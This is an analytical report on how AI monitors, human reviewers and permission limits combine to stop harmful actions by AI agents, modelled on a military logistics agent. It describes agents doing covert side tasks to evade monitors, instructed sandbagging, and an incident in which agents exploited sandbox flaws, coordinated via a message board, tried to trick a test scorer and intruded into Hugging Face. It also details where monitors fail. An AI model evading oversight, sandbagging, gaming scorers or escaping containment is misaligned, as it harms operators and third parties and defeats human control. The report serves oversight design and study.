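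In a separate experiment, METR gave agents a main task and a side task to carry out without alerting the monitor. When GPT-5 was the agent, monitors caught an average of 52 percent of the successful runs from actions alone, and 80 percent when they could also read the reasoning. Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. The experiment was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks, but it suggests that a detection rate is specific to a particular pairing of agent and monitor. If an operator upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor, d will probably fall.

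The earlier breakdown by kind of misbehavior assumed that the monitor misses 80 percent of concealed harm. If it missed 20 percent, as the best auditors did with sandbagging, the number of concealed harmful actions that take effect would fall from 7.9 a year to 2.0, but that would be too optimistic for planning. METR found no severe sandbagging that arose naturally, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model edit the instructions out of the reasoning. Many of the resulting examples are obvious. METR warns that its results may overstate how well monitors would do against agents that are better at hiding their intentions, and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript.

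The results also count whole runs rather than single actions. A monitor can also fail by refusing the task. When Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, both refused to assess the transcripts. A different prompt might well have solved the problem, as they suspect. In deployment, though, every refusal that let an action proceed unexamined would reduce coverage, however well the model detected misbehavior in the actions it did examine.

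### Setting the threshold

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging a run. In its side-task experiment, METR had each monitor score runs from 0 to 1 and set the threshold so that 5 percent of innocent runs exceeded it. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12. A GPT-5 monitor gave a score of 0.03 to a run in which the agent had completed its side task, so the run was not flagged.

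METR found that most monitors accurately described what had happened, including behavior unrelated to the main task, but commonly scored that behavior too low to flag the run. A lower threshold would catch some of those runs but also cause more false alarms.

For the logistics agent, that price is high because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If f is the false-alarm rate and the monitor examines everything, then

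flags per year = N × [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

With d = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the monitor flags 900 harmful actions and 49,950 harmless ones. That is about 139 flags a day, of which two or three are correct. The table shows how these numbers might change as the operator lowers the threshold. The pairs of rates are invented, and the last column assumes that a flag blocks the action in time and that the layers miss harmful actions independently.

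| Detection | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Correct flags | Harmful actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% | 6 |
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 4 |
| 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 2 |
| 98% | 20% | 980 | 199,800 | 0.5% | 0.4 |

The monitor catches 100 more harmful actions in the third row than in the second, but the other two layers would have stopped 98 of them. The lower threshold therefore prevents two more harmful actions a year and adds 39,960 false alarms, about 20,000 for each harmful action prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful action does and what happens to the blocked shipments. An operator who considers the monitor alone would count all 100 as benefit and set the threshold too low. An operator could also set it too high if the other layers catch fewer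 of the monitor's misses than the calculation assumes.

Flags also become less reliable as the agent improves. If p fell to 0.0001 and the monitor kept the same threshold, only about one flag in 560 would be correct, compared with one in 57 now. A person reading the flags might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the monitor had become worse at its job.

Measurements of Anthropic's classifier show the same tradeoff. Its second stage rechecks whatever the first stage flags, which cuts false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises misses from 6.6 to 17 percent. A different threshold can't explain the results on ambiguous tasks, however, because moving a threshold lowers one kind of error and raises the other, and both were much higher on those tasks than in Anthropic's tests. The classifier needed better judgment on those tasks, or clearer instructions from the user, before any choice of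 threshold could help much.

Hall and Thompson think the models they tested raise too many false alarms to be used where an operator must catch nearly every case. But they consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. Some misses and false alarms are acceptable for that purpose, as long as people check enough transcripts to correct for both.

### When the alarm comes

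A monitor that holds each action until it reaches a decision, as auto mode does, has a timeliness of 1 as long as the hold works. Monitors that read an agent's record during or after its work depend on someone to intervene. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, continues with an AI reviewer and an investigating agent, and ends with a human response. The sequence is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

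*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI incident as an example of misbehavior that was easy to notice. The monitoring system flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The monitoring system detected the misbehavior, but whether this counts as a catch in the formula depends on whether the agent could do its harm in under three hours.

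For a monitor of this kind, t is the share of flagged harmful actions that leave enough time for the alarm and the response to prevent their effects. On the logistics network, three hours is enough time to correct a wrong date for next week's convoy, but not to stop stock that has been released to a truck at the gate. Suppose 60 percent of the flagged harmful actions leave at least three hours to respond. With full coverage and 90 percent detection, the monitor's miss rate is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.46, and 9.2 harmful actions a year take effect instead of 2.

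A faster monitor would barely improve that figure. In the OpenAI incident, the alarm took at most 15 minutes of the nearly three hours, so even an instant alarm would have left the agent running for more than two and a half hours. Automatically suspending the agent after a flag would save far more time, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work. At 139 flags a day, the logistics agent would spend much of its time suspended.

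Detection and timeliness also trade off. A check before each action can't use the agent's later actions as evidence, and a series of small stock transfers may look harmless until the last one. A monitor that waits for the whole run can detect the pattern, but by then most of the stock has moved. The detection rates from METR's transcripts come from monitors that read finished runs, so a planner can't combine them with t = 1 from a check that blocks actions one by one. An operator can run both kinds of monitor, but the later one adds protection only when it catches something the first one missed and there is still time to reverse it.

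## Human review and the order of the layers

The logistics example assumes that the human reviewer stops four in five harmful actions, but when Anthropic tested people in a similar role, they stopped about one in seven. How much this gap adds to the yearly count depends on how the operator connects the reviewer to the AI monitor. Even an inattentive reviewer adds some protection if they can stop any action. But if the monitor needs a reviewer's agreement to stop an action, an inattentive reviewer will let through most of the harmful actions the monitor catches.

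### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused the agent's requests to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

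The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell over a session, from about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early to about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Those counts are enough to fill in the rest:

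| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic attributes results like these to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but that is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since a perfect reviewer of the logistics agent would approve 99.9 percent of its actions. Stronger evidence is that testers late in a session refused only 5 percent of dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3 percent of *all* prompts that ordinary users refuse. If the two groups behave alike, the danger of a command had almost stopped affecting the testers' decisions.

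Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. These settings reduce the reviewer's coverage, in addition to any loss of attention. If a quarter of the logistics agent's harmful actions bypassed a reviewer who caught 80 percent of the rest, the reviewer's miss rate would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40, and four harmful actions a year would take effect instead of two.

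Anthropic published the test when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The design is still reasonable, but the testers probably did better in some respects than they would in ordinary use. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas an overreaching agent's request may look like ordinary work. However, they had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful.

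Data from real use point in the same direction. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing.

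Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August results suggest that few people are that careful. But the type of request seems to matter, since users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval and 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users who reject a plan have at least read it, though they may be rejecting it because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

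### Would military reviewers do better?

The testers and the logistics reviewer both face a long run of routine requests with an occasional dangerous one among them. But the testers approve commands to get on with a coding task, while the reviewer is an officer whose job is to check fuel shipments and who may have to answer for a convoy that goes to the wrong depot. Trained reviewers with that responsibility probably catch more than 13.6 percent, but the available military experiments did not measure this.

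They looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good. Automation bias has contributed to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians did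 so in 9.0 percent.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, but a miss rate should count only trials in which it was wrong. For those trials, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both figures are far below 86.4 percent and also below the 20 percent in the logistics example.

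Using them there would be a mistake, because each participant had committed to an answer before seeing the advice and made only ten decisions. The logistics reviewer starts from an action the agent has already proposed, and may be reviewing the three-hundredth of the day. The cadet result also covers only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. These matter more for a reviewer who works behind an AI monitor, because any harmful action the monitor missed looks as if it has passed a check.

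Participants in an Israeli experiment showed more distrust of AI than deference to it. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the experiment, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants decided whether to approve military strikes, and they were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study used a close replica of a real targeting system and 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

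The study *Black Box Warfare* (2026) compares advice from an AI with advice from an analyst. It gives no miss rate, because people can trust the AI less than the analyst and still approve most of its bad recommendations. The field evidence is also disputed. The paper, as quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security, describes reports that operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong.

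Whether distrust makes the logistics network safer depends on which AI the reviewer distrusts. A reviewer who distrusts the agent refuses more of its actions and misses fewer harmful ones, but one who distrusts the monitor may dismiss a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. People may also disregard such a system without actively distrusting it. Simulations described by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may sometimes not consider a decision-support tool's output at all.

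A more reliable agent could make its reviewer less reliable. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If better training halved the logistics agent's harmful actions to 500 a year, but the reviewer relaxed and began to miss 40 percent of them instead of 20, two a year would still take effect (500 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1).

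A miss rate of 0.2 looks optimistic for a reviewer who reads everything. If attention fades after 50 prompts, as it did among Anthropic's testers, reviewing the agent's 2,740 actions a day would take about 55 fresh sessions. Even within their first 50 prompts, where they did best, the testers missed about 83 percent. Their measured miss rate of 86.4 percent may be too pessimistic for trained staff, so both 0.2 and 0.864 are worth using in the calculation.

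### Two ways to connect the monitor and the reviewer

The baseline of two harmful actions a year assumes an any-layer-stops arrangement, in which each layer sees every action and can stop it alone. With independent misses, the share of harmful actions that gets past the monitor and the reviewer is

m1 × m2 = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

In an all-must-flag arrangement, the reviewer sees only what the monitor has flagged, and the action stops only if the reviewer confirms the flag. The monitor flags 900 harmful actions, of which the reviewer confirms 720. The 180 that the reviewer wrongly clears go ahead, as do the 100 that the monitor never flagged. The share that gets past the pair is

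1 − (1 − m1) × (1 − m2) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

When the permission limit can still stop actions on its own, 28 harmful actions a year take effect. The monitor and the reviewer have the same miss rates as before, but there are 14 times as many harmful actions.

It is also higher than it would be without the reviewer. If the monitor blocked everything it flagged without human review, 100 harmful actions would reach the permission limit and 10 would take effect. The table shows how the reviewer's miss rate affects both arrangements, with m1 and m3 fixed at 0.1 and misses assumed independent.

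| Reviewer | Reviewer's miss rate | Harmful actions a year if any layer can stop them | Harmful actions a year if the reviewer must confirm flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Logistics example | 0.20 | 2 | 28 |
| Testers early in a session | 0.83 | 8.3 | 84.7 |
| Testers overall | 0.864 | 8.6 | 87.8 |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 0.95 | 9.5 | 95.5 |

At the testers' overall miss rate of 86 percent, a reviewer who can stop any action prevents only 1.4 of the 10 harmful actions that the other layers let through. But a reviewer who must confirm every flag before an action is stopped lets through almost 78 in addition to those 10. Even a perfect reviewer can't bring the total under that rule below 10, because nobody reviews the actions the monitor failed to flag. On these assumptions, a reviewer with the testers' miss rate who can stop any action prevents more harmful actions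 than a perfect reviewer who only confirms flags.

Operators still have good reasons to want confirmation. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless actions and the reviewer would wrongly refuse 1 percent, the any-layer-stops arrangement blocks about 59,400 legitimate actions a year, compared with about 500 under the all-must-flag arrangement. Requiring all layers to flag also cuts the reviewer's work from 2,740 actions a day to about 139. A confirming reviewer therefore reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through, so an operator is wrong to count that person as an additional layer against harm.

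Results from Anthropic's testers provide a check on both formulas. The classifier alone missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If either the tester or the classifier could have blocked a command, 110 would have gone through (10.4 percent), 6 fewer than the classifier alone missed. If blocking a command had required both to object, 916 would have gone through (87.0 percent), an increase of 800 over the classifier alone. That increase is likely to be too high, because the testers had not seen a warning and a visible flag would probably have made them more careful. But a reviewer who confirmed only half of the classifier's correct blocks would still have released about 470 dangerous commands.

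The misses in this test were not quite independent. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that both the testers and the classifier would miss about 100 commands, but they both missed 110. Testers missed 95 percent of the commands the classifier had missed and 85 percent of those it had blocked. If the logistics reviewer also missed 95 percent of what got past the monitor, 9.5 harmful actions a year would take effect instead of 8.6 in the arrangement where any layer can stop an action, and the reviewer would stop only about 0.5 a year.

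The same overlap slightly helps the all-must-flag arrangement. For any two layers, correlated or not,

share missed if either can stop it + share missed if both must flag it = m1 + m2

In the logistics example, the shares missed under the two arrangements add up to the sum of the layers' miss rates, since 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.1 + 0.2. When the layers tend to miss the same actions, the share missed rises if an action gets through only when both layers miss it, and falls by the same amount if one miss is enough.

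The order of the layers matters less than what each layer has the power to do. Neither formula changes if m1 and m2 swap places. If any layer can stop an action, putting the monitor first means the reviewer doesn't have to check the actions the monitor has already blocked, but that still leaves about 2,600 a day. Order can change the miss rates, though, because a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict before deciding may simply adopt it. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favors designs requiring people to verify a system's output independently. The logistics operator could get some of that benefit by recording the reviewer's decision before showing the monitor's.

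Real systems can mix the two arrangements. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer route or ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Whenever the user can approve a blocked action, it is stopped only if both the classifier and the user reject it. Anthropic doesn't let users override the block on some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, which the classifier should never approve. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

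### What a confirming stage costs

The two-stage classifier in auto mode is itself an all-must-flag arrangement, because it blocks an action only if both the fast filter and the slower stage object. Anthropic measured the effect of the slower stage on artificial attacks as well as real cases:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
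| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The all-must-flag formula gives the slower stage's own error rate. The fast filter catches 93.4 percent of the real cases, and the two stages together catch 83 percent, so the slower stage confirms 83 / 93.4, or about 89 percent, of the dangerous actions it receives and releases the other 11 percent. It releases about 95 percent of the harmless ones. Neither calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, because both rates cover only actions the fast filter had flagged. The 11 percent is a rough estimate, because there were only 52 real cases and the slower stage added five or six misses. Misses on the artificial attempts also rose, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

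This looks like a good trade for a coding tool, and it might suit the logistics network too. If the rates carried over, the classifier's decision blocked an action outright, and the reviewer could also stop any action, the fast filter alone would leave the network with about 84,900 false alarms and 1.3 harmful actions a year. With both stages, it would have about 4,000 false alarms and 3.4 harmful actions. An operator might well accept about two more harmful actions a year to avoid about 81,000 interruptions.

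The tradeoff is worse if the reviewer is weak. If the reviewer has the testers' miss rate of 86.4 percent, harmful actions rise from 5.7 to 14.7 a year, so the same reduction in false alarms adds nine harmful actions a year instead of two.

### Figures that companies leave out

Frontier developers put human review at the end of a longer chain when they monitor their own internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the chain. A monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious activity. Later filters may discard some of the flagged transcripts. People then examine the transcripts that reach them, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

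If each step handles only what the previous one passes on, its losses add to the total. The shares in this example are invented:

| Step | Share that continues | Harmful actions still on the way to being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the action | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 855 |
| The flag survives later filters and reaches a person | 90% | 770 |
| The person escalates it | 80% | 616 |
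| Someone acts in time to prevent the harm | 70% | 431 |

The chain stops 431 of the 1,000 harmful actions and misses 569, and 57 of those missed take effect despite the permission limit. A reader who knew only that the monitor flags 90 percent of test attacks would expect only 10 to take effect.

Most of the missing shares are not public. According to GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about this kind of monitoring. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that imitate what a misaligned AI might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an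 attack and its detection. These measures closely match the steps in the table. GovAI also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, because otherwise the reported shares would not describe real attacks.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused, or 96 percent, but only 89 percent of all 1,053 commands. Measuring the classifier only on the commands that people caught would have put its miss rate at 4 percent instead of 11. The gap could be much wider with subtler misbehavior.

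Outside these two companies, there are few practices to borrow. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, says that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment are in their early stages.

### When an escalation counts as a catch

An escalation passes a decision to someone with more authority or more time. It stops nothing until that person acts, so a developer that counts escalations as catches will report a miss rate that is too low.

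OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face intrusion is an example. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, one of the company's teams saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about related activity. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a test that were communicating with one another and reaching beyond their environment, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When OpenAI repaired the affected system in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the messages. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 9.

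Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The distinction matters for the calculation because a better detector would have helped only with the missed signs. On June 27 the tool worked and the investigators did their jobs, but the decision not to stop the test was a failure. Stopping it might not have prevented the later intrusion, since agents found new ways out after the July repairs, but it would at least have given OpenAI twelve days to learn what the agents were doing.

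For the logistics agent, let a be the share of confirmed flags on which someone acts in time. In the all-must-flag arrangement, the share of harmful actions that gets past the monitor and reviewer becomes

1 − (1 − m1) × (1 − m2) × a

With a = 0.7, the reviewer still confirms 720 harmful actions, but the staff stop only 504 of them. The remaining 216 and the 280 that the reviewer did not confirm make 496 that reach the permission limit, and about 50 a year take effect instead of 28.

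An operator can avoid some of this loss by having the network hold each flagged shipment until a person releases it. An unread alert then only delays the shipment, whereas if flagged shipments go ahead unless a person stops them, every unread alert about a harmful action is a miss. Holding shipments means the same fatigue does less damage, provided that tired reviewers leave alerts unread rather than approve everything to clear the queue. The pressure to approve would be strong, with units waiting for fuel and about 139 flags a day, nearly all of them false.

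## Permission limits: what they block and what they leave open

A permission limit checks each action against a fixed rule, so unlike the AI monitor and the human reviewer, it can stop a harmful action without recognizing it as harmful. If the logistics agent has no credential for the ammunition system, it can't release ammunition, whether it misread a record, followed a planted instruction or meant to do harm. Because the limit doesn't depend on the agent's intent or explanations, its misses may overlap less with the monitor's than a second AI model's would.

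Permission limits never block a harmful action that the rules allow, but they can make a harm smaller as well as less likely. A cap of 10,000 liters on each fuel transfer won't prevent a transfer to the wrong depot, but it limits how much fuel that transfer can send there.

### The main kinds of limit

Read-only access lets an agent look up records without changing them. If the logistics agent needs the fuel records only to plan convoys, read-only access prevents harmful edits with almost no effect on its work. The agent can still misreport what it read, and a person who trusts the report may act on the error.

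Network isolation limits which machines an agent can reach. Its strength depends on what the permitted machines can do. If the agent is allowed to contact a server that can reach the internet, a flaw in that server may give the agent internet access.

A spending cap of $50,000 per order still allows forty orders totaling $2 million, so the operator also needs a cap on the daily total. Rate caps limit how many actions the agent can take before someone intervenes. If a cap allows r stock releases an hour and people need T hours to stop a misbehaving agent, the agent can make at most r × T releases in that time. The logistics agent averages 114 actions an hour, or about 340 in three hours, which is roughly how long OpenAI took to stop the run that Rein described. With a cap of 20 releases an hour, at most 60 of those 340 actions could release stock.

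For weapons, the usual limit is a separate release authority. The agent may prepare a release, but another person or system holds the credential needed to carry it out. Only the agent's lack of that credential counts as a permission limit. The person who holds the credential often decides using information the agent supplied, and any mistake in that decision counts toward the human reviewer's miss rate.

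### Why a perfect limit would barely help

Let a be the share of harmful actions that lie within the agent's legitimate permissions, and let ε be the rate at which the limit fails on the rest, for example because of a software flaw or a wrong setting. The whole share a gets through, as does a fraction ε of the remaining 1 − a, so

m3 = a + (1 − a) × ε

With a = 0.08 and ε = 0.02, the rules allow 80 of the 1,000 harmful actions. They forbid the other 920, but the limit fails to block about 18 of those. The miss rate is therefore 0.098, which the logistics example rounds to 0.1. The table shows what happens when a or ε changes, with the other two layers unchanged and all misses independent.

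| Case | a | ε | m3 | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics example | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 2.0 |
| The limit never fails | 0.08 | 0 | 0.080 | 1.6 |
| Rules allow half as many harmful actions | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.059 | 1.2 |
| Rules allow half of all harmful actions | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.510 | 10.2 |
| The limit fails completely | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Perfecting the limit would prevent about one harmful action every three years. Better security engineering can't push m3 below a, the share of harmful actions that break no rule.

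The value of 0.08 is also hard to achieve. The agent's job is to reroute shipments, so its permissions would normally allow it to send fuel to the wrong depot. To forbid 92 percent of harmful actions, the operator would need narrow rules, such as one that refuses any destination missing from the approved request. That rule would also block a convoy that had to divert around a washed-out bridge. With broader permissions, a could easily be 0.5, and ten harmful actions a year would take effect.

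Checking actions one at a time can also leave a, the share of harm the rules allow, higher than the operator expects. OpenAI describes a long-running model that took a series of steps to get around a security scanner, and said so in its reasoning and its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions. A fixed rule can only roughly imitate this by keeping running totals. If ε is 0.02, the miss rate of 0.55 assumed earlier for concealed harm implies that the rules allow 54 percent of it.

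### From counts to expected harm

So far the calculation has given a wrong date in a delivery record the same weight as a wrongful release of munitions. To weight them by severity, let s_k be the average damage from an action of class k that takes effect. Then

expected harm per year = N × (p_1 × J_1 × s_1 + p_2 × J_2 × s_2 + …)

where p_k and J_k are the misbehavior rate and joint miss rate for that class. The next table splits the baseline's 1,000 harmful actions by consequence, using invented amounts and the same three miss rates for every class.

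| Class | Attempts a year | Take effect a year | Damage each | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty record | 900 | 1.8 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Misrouted shipment | 95 | 0.19 | $50,000 | $9,500 |
| Wrongful munitions release | 5 | 0.01 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.0 | | $111,300 |

Munitions releases account for 0.5 percent of the attempts and 90 percent of the expected damage. If the operator tightens the rules on records and halves the permission limit's miss rate for them, the yearly count of successful attempts falls from 2.0 to 1.1, but expected damage falls by less than 1 percent. If the operator instead sets up a separate release authority that cuts the limit's miss rate for munitions to 0.01, the count hardly changes, but expected damage falls by 81 percent.

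The benefit of a cap shows up only in the severity term. If a cap on quantity halved the damage from each wrongful munitions release, it would save $50,000 a year on average. But m3 would stay the same, because the smaller release would still be a harmful action that took effect.

The $100,000 is the yearly average of a $10 million loss that happens about once a century. In nearly every year the operator would lose nothing to munitions releases, and the average doesn't show whether the network could absorb the $10 million loss. The formula also doesn't settle how to compare deaths with money, so an operator could reasonably keep a separate total for each.

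### How containment failed at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. They were allowed to connect to an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. OpenAI found that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

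*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most often, they were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

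Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI was responsible. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI led the company to trace the intrusion to its own agents, eleven days after they had regained internet access.

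A single ε describes software flaws in the permission limits poorly. With ε = 0.02, two in every hundred forbidden actions get through, scattered over the year. But once an agent has found a software flaw, any agent that uses it gets through every time until someone repairs it. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a flaw, the chance that at least one found it would be about 70 percent. If the agents shared a message board, the one that found it could tell all the others.

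On the logistics network, a flaw that fully disabled the permission limit for eleven days would raise the limit's average miss rate for the year to about 0.126. If the agent attempted no more harmful actions than usual, 2.5 would succeed that year instead of 2. The Hugging Face case suggests that the agent might attempt many more, since the company recorded over 17,000 events in the attackers' log.

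The test also relied mostly on containment, because the production safeguards were off and the monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning did not cover the test. If the logistics agent had only its permission limit, about 98 harmful actions a year would take effect. The missing safeguards affected the misbehavior rate too. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

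OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behavior. The METR and Redwood inquiry did not check the estimate because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the testing environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws. Both accounts could be accurate, because testing finds only the flaws that the testers are able to find. It therefore gives little basis for estimating ε against a more capable agent.

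### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, high-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from the hardware they share. Two layers of network isolation surround that code, one at the sandbox and one across the computing cluster. If each layer failed independently 2 percent of the time, both would fail at once 0.04 percent of the time.

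For the logistics agent, lowering ε to 0.0004 would reduce m3 only to 0.080. Lowering ε could help much more in a research sandbox. An agent with no legitimate reason to go online has no permitted route to the internet, so for harm that requires internet access, a is close to zero and nearly all of m3 comes from ε. Removing the package service helped differently, by taking away a permission that the agents had been able to turn into internet access.

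OpenAI also warns that human error, or several apparently unrelated changes, can open a gap in an environment that was secure when the company tested it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that something similar happened within weeks, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI's own monitors detected the escape, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

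In October OpenAI reported that it had moved frontier training to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Finding such flaws in a test is much better than learning of them from Hugging Face, but they show that ε was still above zero after the first round of repairs. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

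The same outlet reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. Calculating a failure rate from that number would require knowing how many runs there were, or how many times agents tried to escape.

Other changes shorten the time an agent has after it gets out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The logistics agent would take about one action in that time. If Control Room goes down, model output stops as well, so an outage interrupts the work instead of removing the protection. The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the model, which can take much longer. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The logistics agent would take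 about 57 actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI now pauses the work automatically when a research model reaches the internet, which removes that delay for one kind of escape.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) is the main US policy on such limits for weapons. One of its stated purposes is to minimize the "probability and consequences" of failures. These correspond closely to the two parts of the severity calculation, since a limit can reduce either the chance that a harmful action takes effect or the damage it does.

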